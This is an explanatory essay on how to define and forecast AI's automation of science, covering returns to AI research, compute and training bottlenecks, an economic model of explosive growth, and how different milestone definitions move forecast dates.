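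The number of automated AI researchers could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours, so the computers could support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI would have no customers to serve. If only a tenth of the computers were used for research, they could still support 2 million researchers, compared with the few thousand people at leading companies.

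Whether this speed-up would grow or fade depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

rate of improvement in software = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how much harder each improvement gets as software improves. Once AI does all the research, they assume that labour grows in proportion to software quality, so one can replace E with A times a constant. Dividing both sides by A then gives

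growth rate of software = constant × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. If r is greater than 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If r is less than 1, progress slows even though the number of AI researchers is still growing.

#### Estimates of r

The main estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. Their central values, based on past data on three subfields of AI research, are between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.39.

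Chan, Winter and colleagues work out what that average would imply. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. With an r of 1.39, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so after nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now. In the equation, infinitely many more doublings would follow within the next two months. That can't happen, because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

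Small changes in r make a large difference. In the table below, β is fixed at 1.01, λ varies to give different values of r, and the initial doubling time is 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 121% | About 2 years |
| 1 | 100% | 4.5 months |
| 1.2 | 87% | About 6 weeks |
| 1.39 | 76% | 12 days |
| 1.9 | 53% | 11 hours |

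The uncertainty about r covers this entire range. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1. A forecaster who accepts the central estimates should expect acceleration but should not be very surprised if progress slows.

The true value of r may also be lower than the estimates. In the past, computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from more computing power. If so, r would be smaller in a loop that runs on fixed hardware. An average λ of 1.40 may be a sign of this problem. It means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace, which is strange when researchers often duplicate one another's work.

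Two other problems bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, such as better use of tools. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, although no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace an exceptional one. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each subfield, which could make r either too high or too low.

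### Computing power and training time

The equation leaves out experiments. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and in a software-driven loop the number of chips stays roughly fixed. Eth and Davidson suggest that better algorithms would help by letting researchers run more experiments on the same hardware.

This answer works only if experiments don't have to grow with the models. Suppose a new technique halves the computing power required for any given result. Each old experiment now needs half as much computing power, but a company can also train a model that is, in effect, twice as large. If testing ideas for the larger model requires experiments twice as large, the company can run no more of them than before. Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest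 training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale, although researchers already extrapolate from very small models.

OpenAI's experience in August is slight evidence that chips are scarce. When it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, computing power for experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other work onto the chips, making up for about 85% of the drop. They seem to have had worthwhile experiments waiting for chips, and faster researchers might mostly have added to the number waiting.

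#### From faster researchers to faster progress

Guesses differ on how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa put it at about 3.5 times. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed about 5 times in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic's estimate was roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, which it reported as about 4 times, so around 40 times. Redwood was very sceptical of that figure.

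In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If overall progress rises as a fixed power of the researchers' speed, each guess gives a different result for the company:

| Whose guess | Researcher speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if researchers are 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 times | 4.0 times |
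| Redwood Research | 5 times | 2.9 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 1.6 times |

The contribution of 1.7 or 1.8 times implied by METR's study is closest to Anthropic's row, but the other rows would fit as well if employees overrate themselves. With Kwa's figure, a 1.75-fold gain in progress would mean researchers were really about 2.7 times as fast, and with Redwood's, about 3.7 times.

The polls seem likely to overrate AI. METR considered them very weak evidence, and in May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its questions and their framing. Counts of code are also weak evidence. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, but some of it may be wordier than code people write, and some may be low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

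The disagreement determines how much an automated workforce could achieve. If Anthropic is right, making researchers 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress less than 4 times, compared with more than 40 times on Kwa's figure. Both calculations assume that the power stays fixed at such extremes. If researchers and chips are as hard to substitute for each other as Erdil and Barnett think possible, the speedup would have a ceiling and the loop would stop early.

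#### Waiting for models to train

Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the example with an r of 1.39, the third doubling would take less time than that, so training could hold up the loop long before progress became extremely fast. Companies might get round this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability with a shorter run. Chan, Winter and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much training time would slow progress or how much either approach could help.

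Some tasks within AI research may also resist automation. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, much as Jones and Tonetti would predict. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in the conclusion.

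#### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues whose summary METR published in July 2026, defines self-sustaining acceleration as the point at which AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training. Chan, Winter and colleagues, citing that paper, write that the productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the level needed, though gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. METR's later study of Anthropic is consistent with this, since a company can double its pace while hiring people and buying chips and still be some way from acceleration that would continue without more of either.

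Automated AI research would very plausibly give AI progress a one-off speedup, since adding millions of competent researchers would presumably help even if chips were scarce. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on r, on how experiments scale and on training time, and there is too little data to settle any of the three.

### From AI research to the rest of science

Faster AI research produces AI that is much better at something, but it leads to the automation of the rest of science only if that AI is also better at biology, geology and the other remaining fields. For a long time, AI improved mainly by learning from internet text and from examples that experts supplied. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has instead come from models that make many attempts at a problem and learn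 from which attempts succeed. This works well when a computer can check the answer quickly. AI research has some of this advantage, because an agent can change a program and soon see whether it runs better.

Checking a result in biology may require an experiment that takes weeks, costs thousands of dollars and gives an ambiguous answer. When Epoch AI looked for signs that AI capabilities had accelerated, it found them mostly in measures of programming and mathematics, and it warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. AI companies might therefore automate their own research, double their pace several times over, and end up with systems that are superb at tasks a computer can check but only somewhat better at cell biology.

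The usual reply is that better AI will learn from less data. This is partly true by definition, since doing the same task with less data is one kind of software improvement. There is also good reason to think it possible, because many human biologists become competent researchers within about ten years by learning from slow, noisy and expensive experiments. Slow feedback therefore can't make the skill unlearnable. An AI that learned as efficiently as a graduate student could acquire it from a similar amount of experience, and a company could then copy the trained system thousands of times.

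The reply is more convincing about what is eventually possible than about timing. Nobody appears to have shown that AI research makes models need fewer biology experiments as quickly as it makes them better at code. Learning is also only part of the difficulty. If a drug project needs ten month-long rounds of cell experiments and then a trial that follows patients for five years, a better AI might choose its experiments so well that three rounds are enough, but that would save only seven months out of nearly six years.

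Slow trials don't prevent AI from meeting the bar in medicine, because the bar is whether AI can replace human researchers, who also have to wait for patients. Laboratory work is a bigger obstacle. Better software might control robots more skilfully, but somebody still has to build the robots and install them. Chan, Winter and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or cyber operations long before it becomes superhuman in general.

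### Where the turning point falls

Suppose that AI passes in AI research in 2028 and software becomes ten times as efficient over the next year. Progress then stalls because there are too few chips for experiments, and AI doesn't pass in most laboratory fields until 2045. The single-field rule would date the automation of science to 2028, but few people living through those years would agree, because most research would still need people for another 17 years.

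The rule can also be too slow. Epoch notes that an intelligence explosion could start well before AI fully automates AI research, because AI would already be helping researchers a great deal. METR similarly argued that Anthropic's February Risk Report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October 2026, when Claude was not fully autonomous in any area of research that the company measured. Measuring the speed of AI progress, or using Cunningham's self-sustaining acceleration as the milestone, would be a better way to tell when that speed changes.

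This definition is hard to apply in practice because one private company, or a few, would hold nearly all the evidence. Only an AI company's staff can see who is running its experiments, whereas a biologist can see whether nearby laboratories still employ people. Anthropic's redactions show how little outsiders may learn even from a study with good access. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that it may be difficult either to detect an intelligence explosion or to rule one out in advance.

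### Chip design and AI production as alternatives

A forecaster who thinks a lack of computing power will stop the software loop could choose chip design instead of AI research. AI already helps design chips, and better chips would allow more experiments. But a design is useless until a factory makes it, and hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. Better chips have long powered better chip-design tools without an explosion of progress. AI could therefore automate chip design without making the supply of computing power grow any faster.

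If AI could run everything Cotra includes in AI production, from chip factories to power plants, a chip shortage would no longer hold back AI progress indefinitely. Automation of other fields would also be much more likely to follow, because robots that can operate and repair a chip factory could probably do most laboratory work.

| Field named | Physical work | Time before an improvement helps the next round | If computing power limits software progress |
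|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Very little | Days to months | The loop may stall |
| Chip design | Little | Years | Relief comes slowly and needs human-run factories |
| AI production | A great deal | Years | AI can remove the limit itself |

The drawback of AI production as a milestone is that it would come late. Mathematics, computing and perhaps much of the social sciences need no robots, so AI could automate them long before it could build a power plant without people. Some laboratory sciences need far less machinery than a chip factory does. AI production might be a very reliable sign that the rest of science could be automated, but much of science probably would have been automated before it appeared.

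## How much automation, and in which fields, changes growth

A milestone that names a single field, such as AI research or chip design, leaves out what other fields contribute to it. Better chips let AI researchers run more experiments, better software gets more work out of each chip, and a richer economy can buy more chips. The network model in Davidson and colleagues' April 2026 working paper, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, includes all these links. It shows how much of the work in each part of the economy AI would have to take over before growth became explosive.

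### Following AI labour round the economy

The model has three research sectors and a production sector. Software research makes AI programs more efficient, and hardware research makes chips better. General research covers every other branch of science and technology and raises the productivity of the whole economy. The production sector makes all goods and services, including the chips.

In every sector, AI does some of the tasks and people do the rest. The amount of work that AI can do, or AI labour, equals the quality of the software times the quality of the chips times the number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient is therefore worth as much as twice as many chips. Growth becomes explosive if

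f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A ÷ (1 − α) + f_Y > 1

where

- f_S, f_H, f_A and f_Y are the shares of human tasks that AI has taken over in software research, hardware research, general research and production;
- r_S, r_H and r_A are the returns to research effort in the three research sectors;
- α is capital's share of national income, about 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for labour.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose AI labour rises by 1%. In software research, this has the same effect as f_S percent more labour of every kind, so software eventually gets f_S × r_S percent better. In the same way, chips eventually get f_H × r_H percent better.

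Production grows by f_Y percent once the stock of machines has caught up. General research adds f_A × r_A percent to productivity, which raises output. The economy invests part of the extra output in more machines, which raise output again, and these repeated rounds multiply the initial gain by 1 ÷ (1 − α), or about 1.67, in total. The economy can then buy more chips in proportion to the extra output.

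AI labour is the product of software, chip quality and chip numbers, so percentage gains in the three add up. If they total more than the 1% increase that started the process, each round of gains is larger than the last. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, that growth explodes when a dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

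### The thresholds

Davidson and colleagues take r_S to be 1, r_H to be 5 and r_A to be 0.32. With these values, doubling all the research ever done on chips makes chips 32 times as good, while doubling general research raises productivity by only about 25%. Since 0.32 ÷ 0.6 is 0.53, the condition becomes

1 × f_S + 5 × f_H + 0.53 × f_A + f_Y > 1

For example, if AI did 20% of the tasks in every sector, the sum would be 1.5, so a 10% increase in AI labour would lead to a further increase of about 15%.

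| Where AI takes over tasks | Share of tasks needed | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% | 1 ÷ 7.53 |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 1 ÷ 6 |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 1 ÷ 5 |
| Software research only | 100% | 1 ÷ 1 |
| Production only | 100% | 1 ÷ 1 |
| General research only | Not enough even at 100% | Sum is 0.53 |

Full automation of software research is a borderline case, because the sum then equals 1 and the condition requires more than 1. With a fixed number of chips, software would keep improving at a constant rate. Any extra chips would raise that rate, so even a small contribution from elsewhere would make growth explosive.

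According to the column, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in goods production. But the condition implies that it does five times as much. Ten is roughly the ratio between the effects of automating a task in hardware research and one in general research.

The bottom row of the table is perhaps the most surprising. AI could do all the research in chemistry, medicine, physics and every other field outside software and chips, and growth would still not be explosive. It could be a great deal faster, though. Suppose that the workforce grows by 1% a year and that people still do all the work in the other sectors. By the model's equations, software then improves by 1% a year and chips by 5%, so in the long run output growth, y, satisfies

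y = 1 + 0.53 × (1 + 5 + y)

which gives about 9% a year. Without any automation, the same equations give about 1.5%. Nobody living through such a change would care much that it fell short of a singularity, the point at which output in the model becomes infinite.

Davidson and colleagues also find that 8% automation in every sector would double the growth rate, well short of the 13% needed for an explosion. Each further increase in automation has a larger effect because each round of the feedback loop feeds the next. If every round returns half of what went in, the total is about twice the first round, and if every round returns nine-tenths, the total is ten times the first round.

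### The four rules on one scale

The thresholds are shares of tasks, while the four rules depend on whether whole fields have passed a bar. If AI did 13% of the tasks in every field, the economy would be on the edge of explosive growth, but science would not be automated under any of the four rules. No field would be close to even adequacy, because each would stop if its people left.

When whole fields pass, the effect on growth depends on which ones. The table assumes that people still do all the work in production and in every field that has not passed.

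| Rule | A case that meets it | Sum in the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Every field | All research | 6.53 |
| Majority | Just over half of general research | About 0.3 |
| Majority | Half of general research, and software research | About 1.3 |
| Value-weighted, using university spending | All the life sciences | Below 0.53 |
| Single-field | Software research | 1 |
| Single-field | Hardware research | 5 |

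The majority rule appears twice because cases with the same verdict can have very different growth. If AI automated half of general research and nothing else, the equations above would give long-run growth of about 4% a year. Automating software research too would add only one field to the count but take the sum past the threshold.

Automating every field is far more than an explosion requires, since the sum is more than six times the threshold even if production is left to people. Automating a single field comes close to the threshold, so the case for defining the automation of science by AI research alone is stronger than that field's small share of spending would suggest. But by the same reasoning, chip research would be a better choice.

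The coefficients in the condition can also serve as weights for the value-weighted rule. Coefficients of 1, 5 and 0.53 give weights of 15% for software research, 77% for hardware research and 8% for everything else. American companies spend about 7% of their research budgets on semiconductors and other electronic components, so hardware's weight based on growth is about eleven times its weight based on spending. If the milestone is meant to mark a change in growth, there is good reason to prefer the growth weights, provided the estimate for chips is right.

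### How soon

Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy only just past the threshold may take many decades to reach a singularity. They ran simple simulations, starting from recent trends in AI progress, to see how long it would take in particular cases.

| Automation | Sum in the condition | Years to a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 |
| 80% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.13 | About 16 |
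| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | 16 |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | 9 |

The paper's text gives the last two times in reverse. The order here follows the note to its figure, which must be right because more automation of the same kind can't make the economy slower.

The sum alone doesn't determine the time. Automating 20% of every sector gives a higher sum than the case with full software automation, but takes three years longer. This is probably because software already improves much faster than the rest of the economy. The computation needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, so a loop that runs mainly through software starts out faster.

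The six-year result depends on AI also doing 5% of the tasks of chip designers, other scientists and everyone else. That 5% adds 0.33 to the sum, of which 0.25 comes from hardware research, and without it the case would be borderline. The result is therefore not evidence that automating AI research is enough by itself.

That is a low requirement, and by some measures AI already meets it. If f_S were 26%, the share of AI research that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026, about 11% automation in the other sectors would be enough for explosive growth. But the model counts a task as automated only if AI labour replaces human labour, so using Anthropic's index for f_S would probably overstate how close the economy is to explosive growth.

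### How far to trust the estimates

The condition is only as reliable as the values of r used in it. The values for software come from narrow programs, namely chess engines and computer vision systems. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) list r as 0.825 for the chess engine Stockfish, below the condition's threshold of 1, and about 1.3 for other software in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a set of slides from an earlier stage of the work.

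*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) measures Stockfish's progress by converting its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, into software efficiency, with a gain of 99 points counted as a doubling. It measures research effort by the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, the platform where Stockfish's developers try out changes. These tests use computing power, so the estimate reflects the returns to running more experiments as much as the returns to employing more researchers. Progress also jumped in 2020, when the engine began to evaluate positions with a small neural network, and a single jump like that can shift an estimate based on one program.

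This matters for the single-field rule because the conclusion about software research alone depends on the estimate. At 0.825 the software loop fades, while at 1.3 AI would need to do only 77% of software research to sustain it. The threshold for automation spread evenly across fields falls only from 13.6% to 12.8%, because software contributes a small part of that sum.

Hardware matters much more there. The figure of 5 comes from Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance. According to Trammell and Korinek's review of the economic literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), efficiency doubled about every 18 months while the workforce in chip research grew only a fifth as fast. They add that the figure is right only if chip research gained nothing from progress in other industries, but it surely gained something from optics, chemistry and software.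 If the true value were 2.5, the threshold would rise to 20% for automation spread evenly and to 40% for automation of hardware research alone.

The six-year case is fragile. With the pessimistic values of 0.825 for software and 2.5 for hardware, full software automation plus 5% elsewhere gives a sum of 1.03. Growth is still explosive, but the sum is so close to the threshold that the explosion could take a very long time to arrive.

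Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop alone would keep AI progress accelerating at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The 50% for software fits an r close to 1. The 65% for chip technology is much lower than an r of 5 would imply, which suggests that Forethought doesn't take that estimate at face value either. These odds are not independent evidence, since Davidson works at Forethought and the piece draws on mathematics by two of his co-authors.

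The model has gaps too, not just the data. The simulations use unrealistic investment rates, and the number of chips the economy buys strongly affects how fast the feedback loops run. To derive the condition in the slides, Davidson and colleagues assumed that machines and chips wear out completely and are replaced out of current output. They also note that the model omits construction time, the cost of adjusting quickly, and learning by doing. Omitting construction time overstates the effect of chip research most, because in the model a better chip design improves AI labour without anyone having to build a factory.

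*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists related gaps for future work. Nobody has yet measured the return to research outside steady growth. Existing estimates come from periods when research effort grew at a fairly regular pace, whereas an explosion would multiply that effort many times in a few years.

Critics can also ask why earlier automation didn't set off a growth explosion. Tractors produced more food, which supported more people, who could design better tractors. The slides offer three possible answers. Perhaps farming did put the economy on a path to an explosion that hasn't happened yet. Perhaps returns to research fell too quickly, though they fall more slowly in software and hardware. Or perhaps bottlenecks, which the baseline model leaves out, prevented it.

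### The race between automation and bottlenecks

In the baseline, σ equals 1, so enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of human labour. That is why automating 13% of tasks can be enough. Under this assumption, a billion AI drug designers would eventually compensate for a shortage of people to run trials, which is hard to believe.

Davidson and colleagues also study the case in which σ is below 1. As more AI labour goes into the tasks it can do, each extra unit adds less, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. They call this endogenous dampening and find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset it.

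How fast is fast enough? A standard task model, which Trammell and Korinek set out in their review, allows a rough calculation. Suppose that a sector consists of equally important tasks, that AI labour Z does a share f of them, and that human labour L does the rest. Let s be the percentage by which the sector's effective labour rises when AI labour rises by 1%. Then

s ÷ (1 − s) = (f ÷ (1 − f))^(1/σ) × (Z ÷ L)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

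In the explosion condition, s replaces the f used in the baseline. If σ is 1, s equals f. If σ is below 1, s falls as AI labour grows relative to human labour, unless f rises. To keep s constant, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks, f ÷ (1 − f), must grow in proportion to (Z ÷ L)^(1−σ).

Suppose AI starts with 20% of the tasks and the labour available per task is the same for AI and people, so s is also 20%. The table shows the share of tasks AI must do to keep s at 20%.

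| AI labour per person, compared with the start | Share of tasks needed if σ = 0.5 | Share of tasks needed if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 20% | 20% |
| 100 times | 71% | 86% |
| 10,000 times | 96% | 99.4% |
| 1,000,000 times | 99.6% | 99.97% |

If AI stayed at 20% of tasks while its labour grew a hundredfold, s would fall to about 0.25% at σ = 0.5, and the loop would nearly stop. An economy can therefore cross a breadth threshold, start to accelerate and then fall back below it.

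This could require very fast automation. The column reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, while the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year. Together these trends would increase AI labour about tenfold a year, if efficiency gains in training carry over to running the models. AI's share of tasks would then have to rise from 20% to between 71% and 86% in two years. By comparison, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' share of tasks in American private business took 73 years to rise from about a third to four-fifths.

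This is a reason to doubt the short times in the simulations, which have no bottlenecks, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. Automation might speed up sharply if general-purpose AI can learn many tasks at once. Slower growth in AI labour would also give automation more time to catch up, though growth would be slower in the meantime.

If people keep 3% of the tasks in every sector forever and AI takes over the rest, growth eventually slows. The automated share needed to satisfy the condition keeps rising towards 100%, so at some point it passes 97%, and the condition fails from then on. With even automation and the baseline's values of r, that happens when AI labour per person has grown about 1,300-fold if σ is 0.3, and about 27,000-fold if σ is 0.5. Growth also eventually slows in Jones and Tonetti's simulations when people keep 3% of tasks.

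#### What this means for the every-field rule

The 13% breadth threshold is compatible with the every-field rule because the two concern different kinds of growth. Crossing a breadth threshold can start a period of fast growth, and a 1,300-fold increase in AI labour leaves room for a lot of it. Growth without limit requires that no essential work depend on humans permanently, so even the last 1% can matter.

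Trammell and Korinek point out that when the number of tasks left to people halves, each worker can spend twice as much time on each remaining task. If AI labour is plentiful, each halving multiplies output by 4 at σ = 0.5 and by 2.7 at σ = 0.3. A halving every ten years would therefore give steady growth of about 15% or 10% a year, respectively. Growth would explode only if the halvings came faster and faster.

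Even for growth without limit, the every-field rule may be stricter than necessary. If AI did every task in software and hardware research, those two feedback loops would keep accelerating whatever happened in other fields. But if people kept some essential tasks in both general research and production, those tasks would still limit output, and incomes could rise at a modest pace while AI became ever more capable. For output to grow without limit too, AI would have to do all the essential tasks in either general research or production.

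The model supports replacing the full list of fields with a short one, as Karnofsky suggested in his reply. But it treats all science outside software and chips as a single block, so it can't show whether a field such as the study of cave beetles is essential.

### Automating production or automating research

None of the four definitions requires AI to do anything outside research. This may be a serious omission for economic growth, because Trammell and Korinek find that the case for faster growth is more robust when AI automates production than when it automates research.

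If machines can do all the work of making things, including more machines, output is roughly A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The stock then grows by reinvesting its own output, and a shortage of workers no longer limits it. If people or machines also keep improving the technology, A rises and growth speeds up, so the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next. Labour's share of income falls towards zero.

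This result holds even if AI does no research, because it needs only the ordinary technical progress that people already produce. The result is also why the condition of Davidson and colleagues puts full automation of production on the borderline and not far below it. Trammell and Korinek note that this condition is a more general version of one of their own.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes a similar argument from increasing returns. In standard models, ideas can be reused without limit, so doubling both workers and machines more than doubles output once the extra researchers' ideas are put to use. Population has grown too slowly for this to matter much lately, but AI workers could multiply as fast as the economy could pay for them. The paper considers this argument relatively strong, but accepts that economists who attribute growth to good institutions should be less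 confident that a larger workforce would be enough for explosive growth.

When AI automates research and people still do the production, the outcome depends on r. Trammell and Korinek begin with an estimate of r of about one-third for the whole economy. In their simplest model, long-run productivity growth then rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows at 1% a year, productivity growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5%. That is far below the 9% that automating general research gives in the model of Davidson and colleagues, where software and chips keep improving and so keep adding to the supply of AI researchers.

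Even in the simpler model, there could be a burst of growth first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months, and spending on information-processing equipment was still less than 2% of American GDP, so the number of virtual researchers could rise a long way before spending limited it.

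They also give reasons why r might be higher once AI does the research. Extra computing power could make individual systems larger, whereas hiring more people only adds separate brains that communicate slowly. A laboratory could also copy its best researcher instead of hiring less able ones. One study puts r at about three-fifths after correcting for the declining average ability of researchers. In the simple model, that would raise long-run productivity growth from half the rate of population growth to 1.5 times that rate, which is still not an explosion.

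Other factors could limit growth. Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding researchers might raise the growth rate only up to a ceiling. Companies might also invest less in research, because a firm profits from an invention only until somebody produces a better one, and if inventions came ever faster, the profits from each would shrink towards nothing. In one model, automating part of the research process slows growth for this reason. Finally, research may need information that only ordinary economic activity generates, such as what workers learn on the job, and a million virtual scientists would run short of it if the economy stayed the same size.

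When AI automates both production and research, growth becomes infinite in finite time in most of the cases modeled, even with quite low returns to research. Natural resources limit growth less than one might expect, because they account for under 5% of income and people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth in sunlight. With a resource share of 5%, automating production alone would still raise long-run growth more than tenfold. But if resources become a true bottleneck, growth depends on how fast research can get more out of them. With low returns to research, growth then eventually slows even when AI does everything.

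Science could therefore reach an automation milestone without much change in growth, and growth could take off while people still did most of the research. But automated research would speed up the invention of machines that can do all productive work. Trammell and Korinek suggest that, for this reason, a burst of progress that would be temporary if AI automated only research may be permanent in practice.

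## How the definition moves the forecast date

Two forecasters can agree about when AI will automate each field of science and still publish dates twenty years apart. In an invented example, AI automates mathematics (2% of the value of research) in 2029, AI research (10%) in 2030, chemistry (20%) in 2034, clinical medicine (60%) in 2042 and field ecology (8%) in 2050.

| Rule | Date | What happens in that year |
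|---|---|---|
| Single field (AI research) | 2030 | AI passes in AI research |
| Majority | 2034 | Chemistry becomes the third of the five fields to pass |
| Half of the value | 2042 | Clinical medicine raises the total from 32% to 92% |
| Every field | 2050 | Field ecology passes |

If a journalist asked in 2036 whether AI had automated science, the answer would be yes under two of the definitions and no under the other two, and further evidence about AI could not settle the question.

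In this example, any threshold from 33% to 92% for the value-weighted rule gives 2042, because clinical medicine is so large. The date depends much more on the weights. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from medicine to chemistry would bring the date forward to 2034, since the first three fields would then hold 52% of the value. A difference of that size is plausible, because American drug companies' share of business research spending is about twice their share of the staff.

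The single-field date depends on which field the forecaster names. It would be 2029 for mathematics and 2050 for ecology.

### When the dates are uncertain

A forecaster has a probability for each field, and the definitions combine these probabilities very differently. Suppose there are ten fields, and AI has an 80% chance of passing in each by 2045. If the fields are independent, AI has an 11% chance (0.8^10) of passing in all ten and a 97% chance of passing in a majority, meaning at least six. If the fields are perfectly correlated, AI passes in all of them or in none, so both chances are 80%.

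The truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose there is a 70% chance that by 2045 somebody finds a general method by which AI can learn any kind of research. AI then has a 95% chance of passing in each field if the method is found, and a 45% chance if it isn't. The overall chance for any one field is still 80%, but the chances of passing in several fields together change.

| Requirement | Independent fields | Fields that share a general method | Perfectly correlated fields |
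|---|---|---|---|
| One named field | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| At least six of the ten | 97% | 78% | 80% |
| All ten | 11% | 42% | 80% |

The chance of meeting the every-field rule varies by a factor of seven depending on how the fields are related, even if the forecaster's opinion of each field stays the same. So a forecaster needs a view on that relationship as well as on how hard each field is to automate, unless the forecast is about only one field.

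Independence between fields does not always raise the chance of meeting the majority rule. If AI had a 50% chance of passing in each of ten independent fields, its chance of passing in at least six would be 38%.

The forecast date also depends on how correlated progress is across fields. Suppose that each year AI has a 10% chance of passing in each field where it hasn't yet passed, and that the fields are independent. The median wait, by which there is a 50% chance that AI has passed, is then 6.6 years for one named field, 7.5 years for six of the ten, and nearly 26 years for all ten. The fields are equally hard, so the every-field date is late only because AI will probably take much longer in at least one of them by chance. If AI always passed in all ten at once, the median wait would be 6.6 years under every rule.

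### One general ability or many separate ones

If skill at research is mostly one general ability, the four definitions should give similar dates. Once AI had that ability, it could apply it to chemistry and ecology about as soon as to mathematics, and the remaining gaps between the dates would come from the need for robots, clinical trials and regulatory approval. If each field instead needs its own data, equipment and years of practice, the dates should be decades apart.

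Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has long covered robots and self-driving cars, disagree on a closely related question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra points out that programmers automated the first mental tasks, such as arithmetic and chess, one at a time with special methods. Models then learned to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time, because companies trained them on a very broad range of material. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern, with general-purpose robots taking over many kinds of work together.

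Lee replies that things in the physical world always take longer than people expect. Six years before the conversation, he saw a company's delivery robots working well on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere, but they are not. About ten years ago, the software in Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of cases correctly, but how long it would take to reach 99.99% proved very hard to predict. He also thinks that a cheap, specialised robot that does 90% of a task, with a person doing the rest, usually makes more sense than a humanoid robot.

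AI abilities have also been uneven within software. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt compares the lengths of tasks AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In early 2026, he thought this length was about 20 times greater for programming tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than for the tasks in METR's tests. He had expected a ratio of about 4, and he now considered one well above 100 plausible.

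Greenblatt's explanation is that AI can write its own tests for such jobs and correct its mistakes until the program passes. He thinks AI's judgement is improving more slowly and currently doesn't transfer well between domains. If he is right, progress in coding and mathematics is only weak evidence about when AI will meet the standard in ecology, and forecasters should give the different definitions well-separated dates. A general method could still arrive later, which would quickly close the gaps between fields.

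Survey answers may reflect the same disagreement. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and Anthropic employees what AI would be able to do by 2030. Among the public, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery, but only 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of such a discovery, and over half expected it to be able to do that much of their work.

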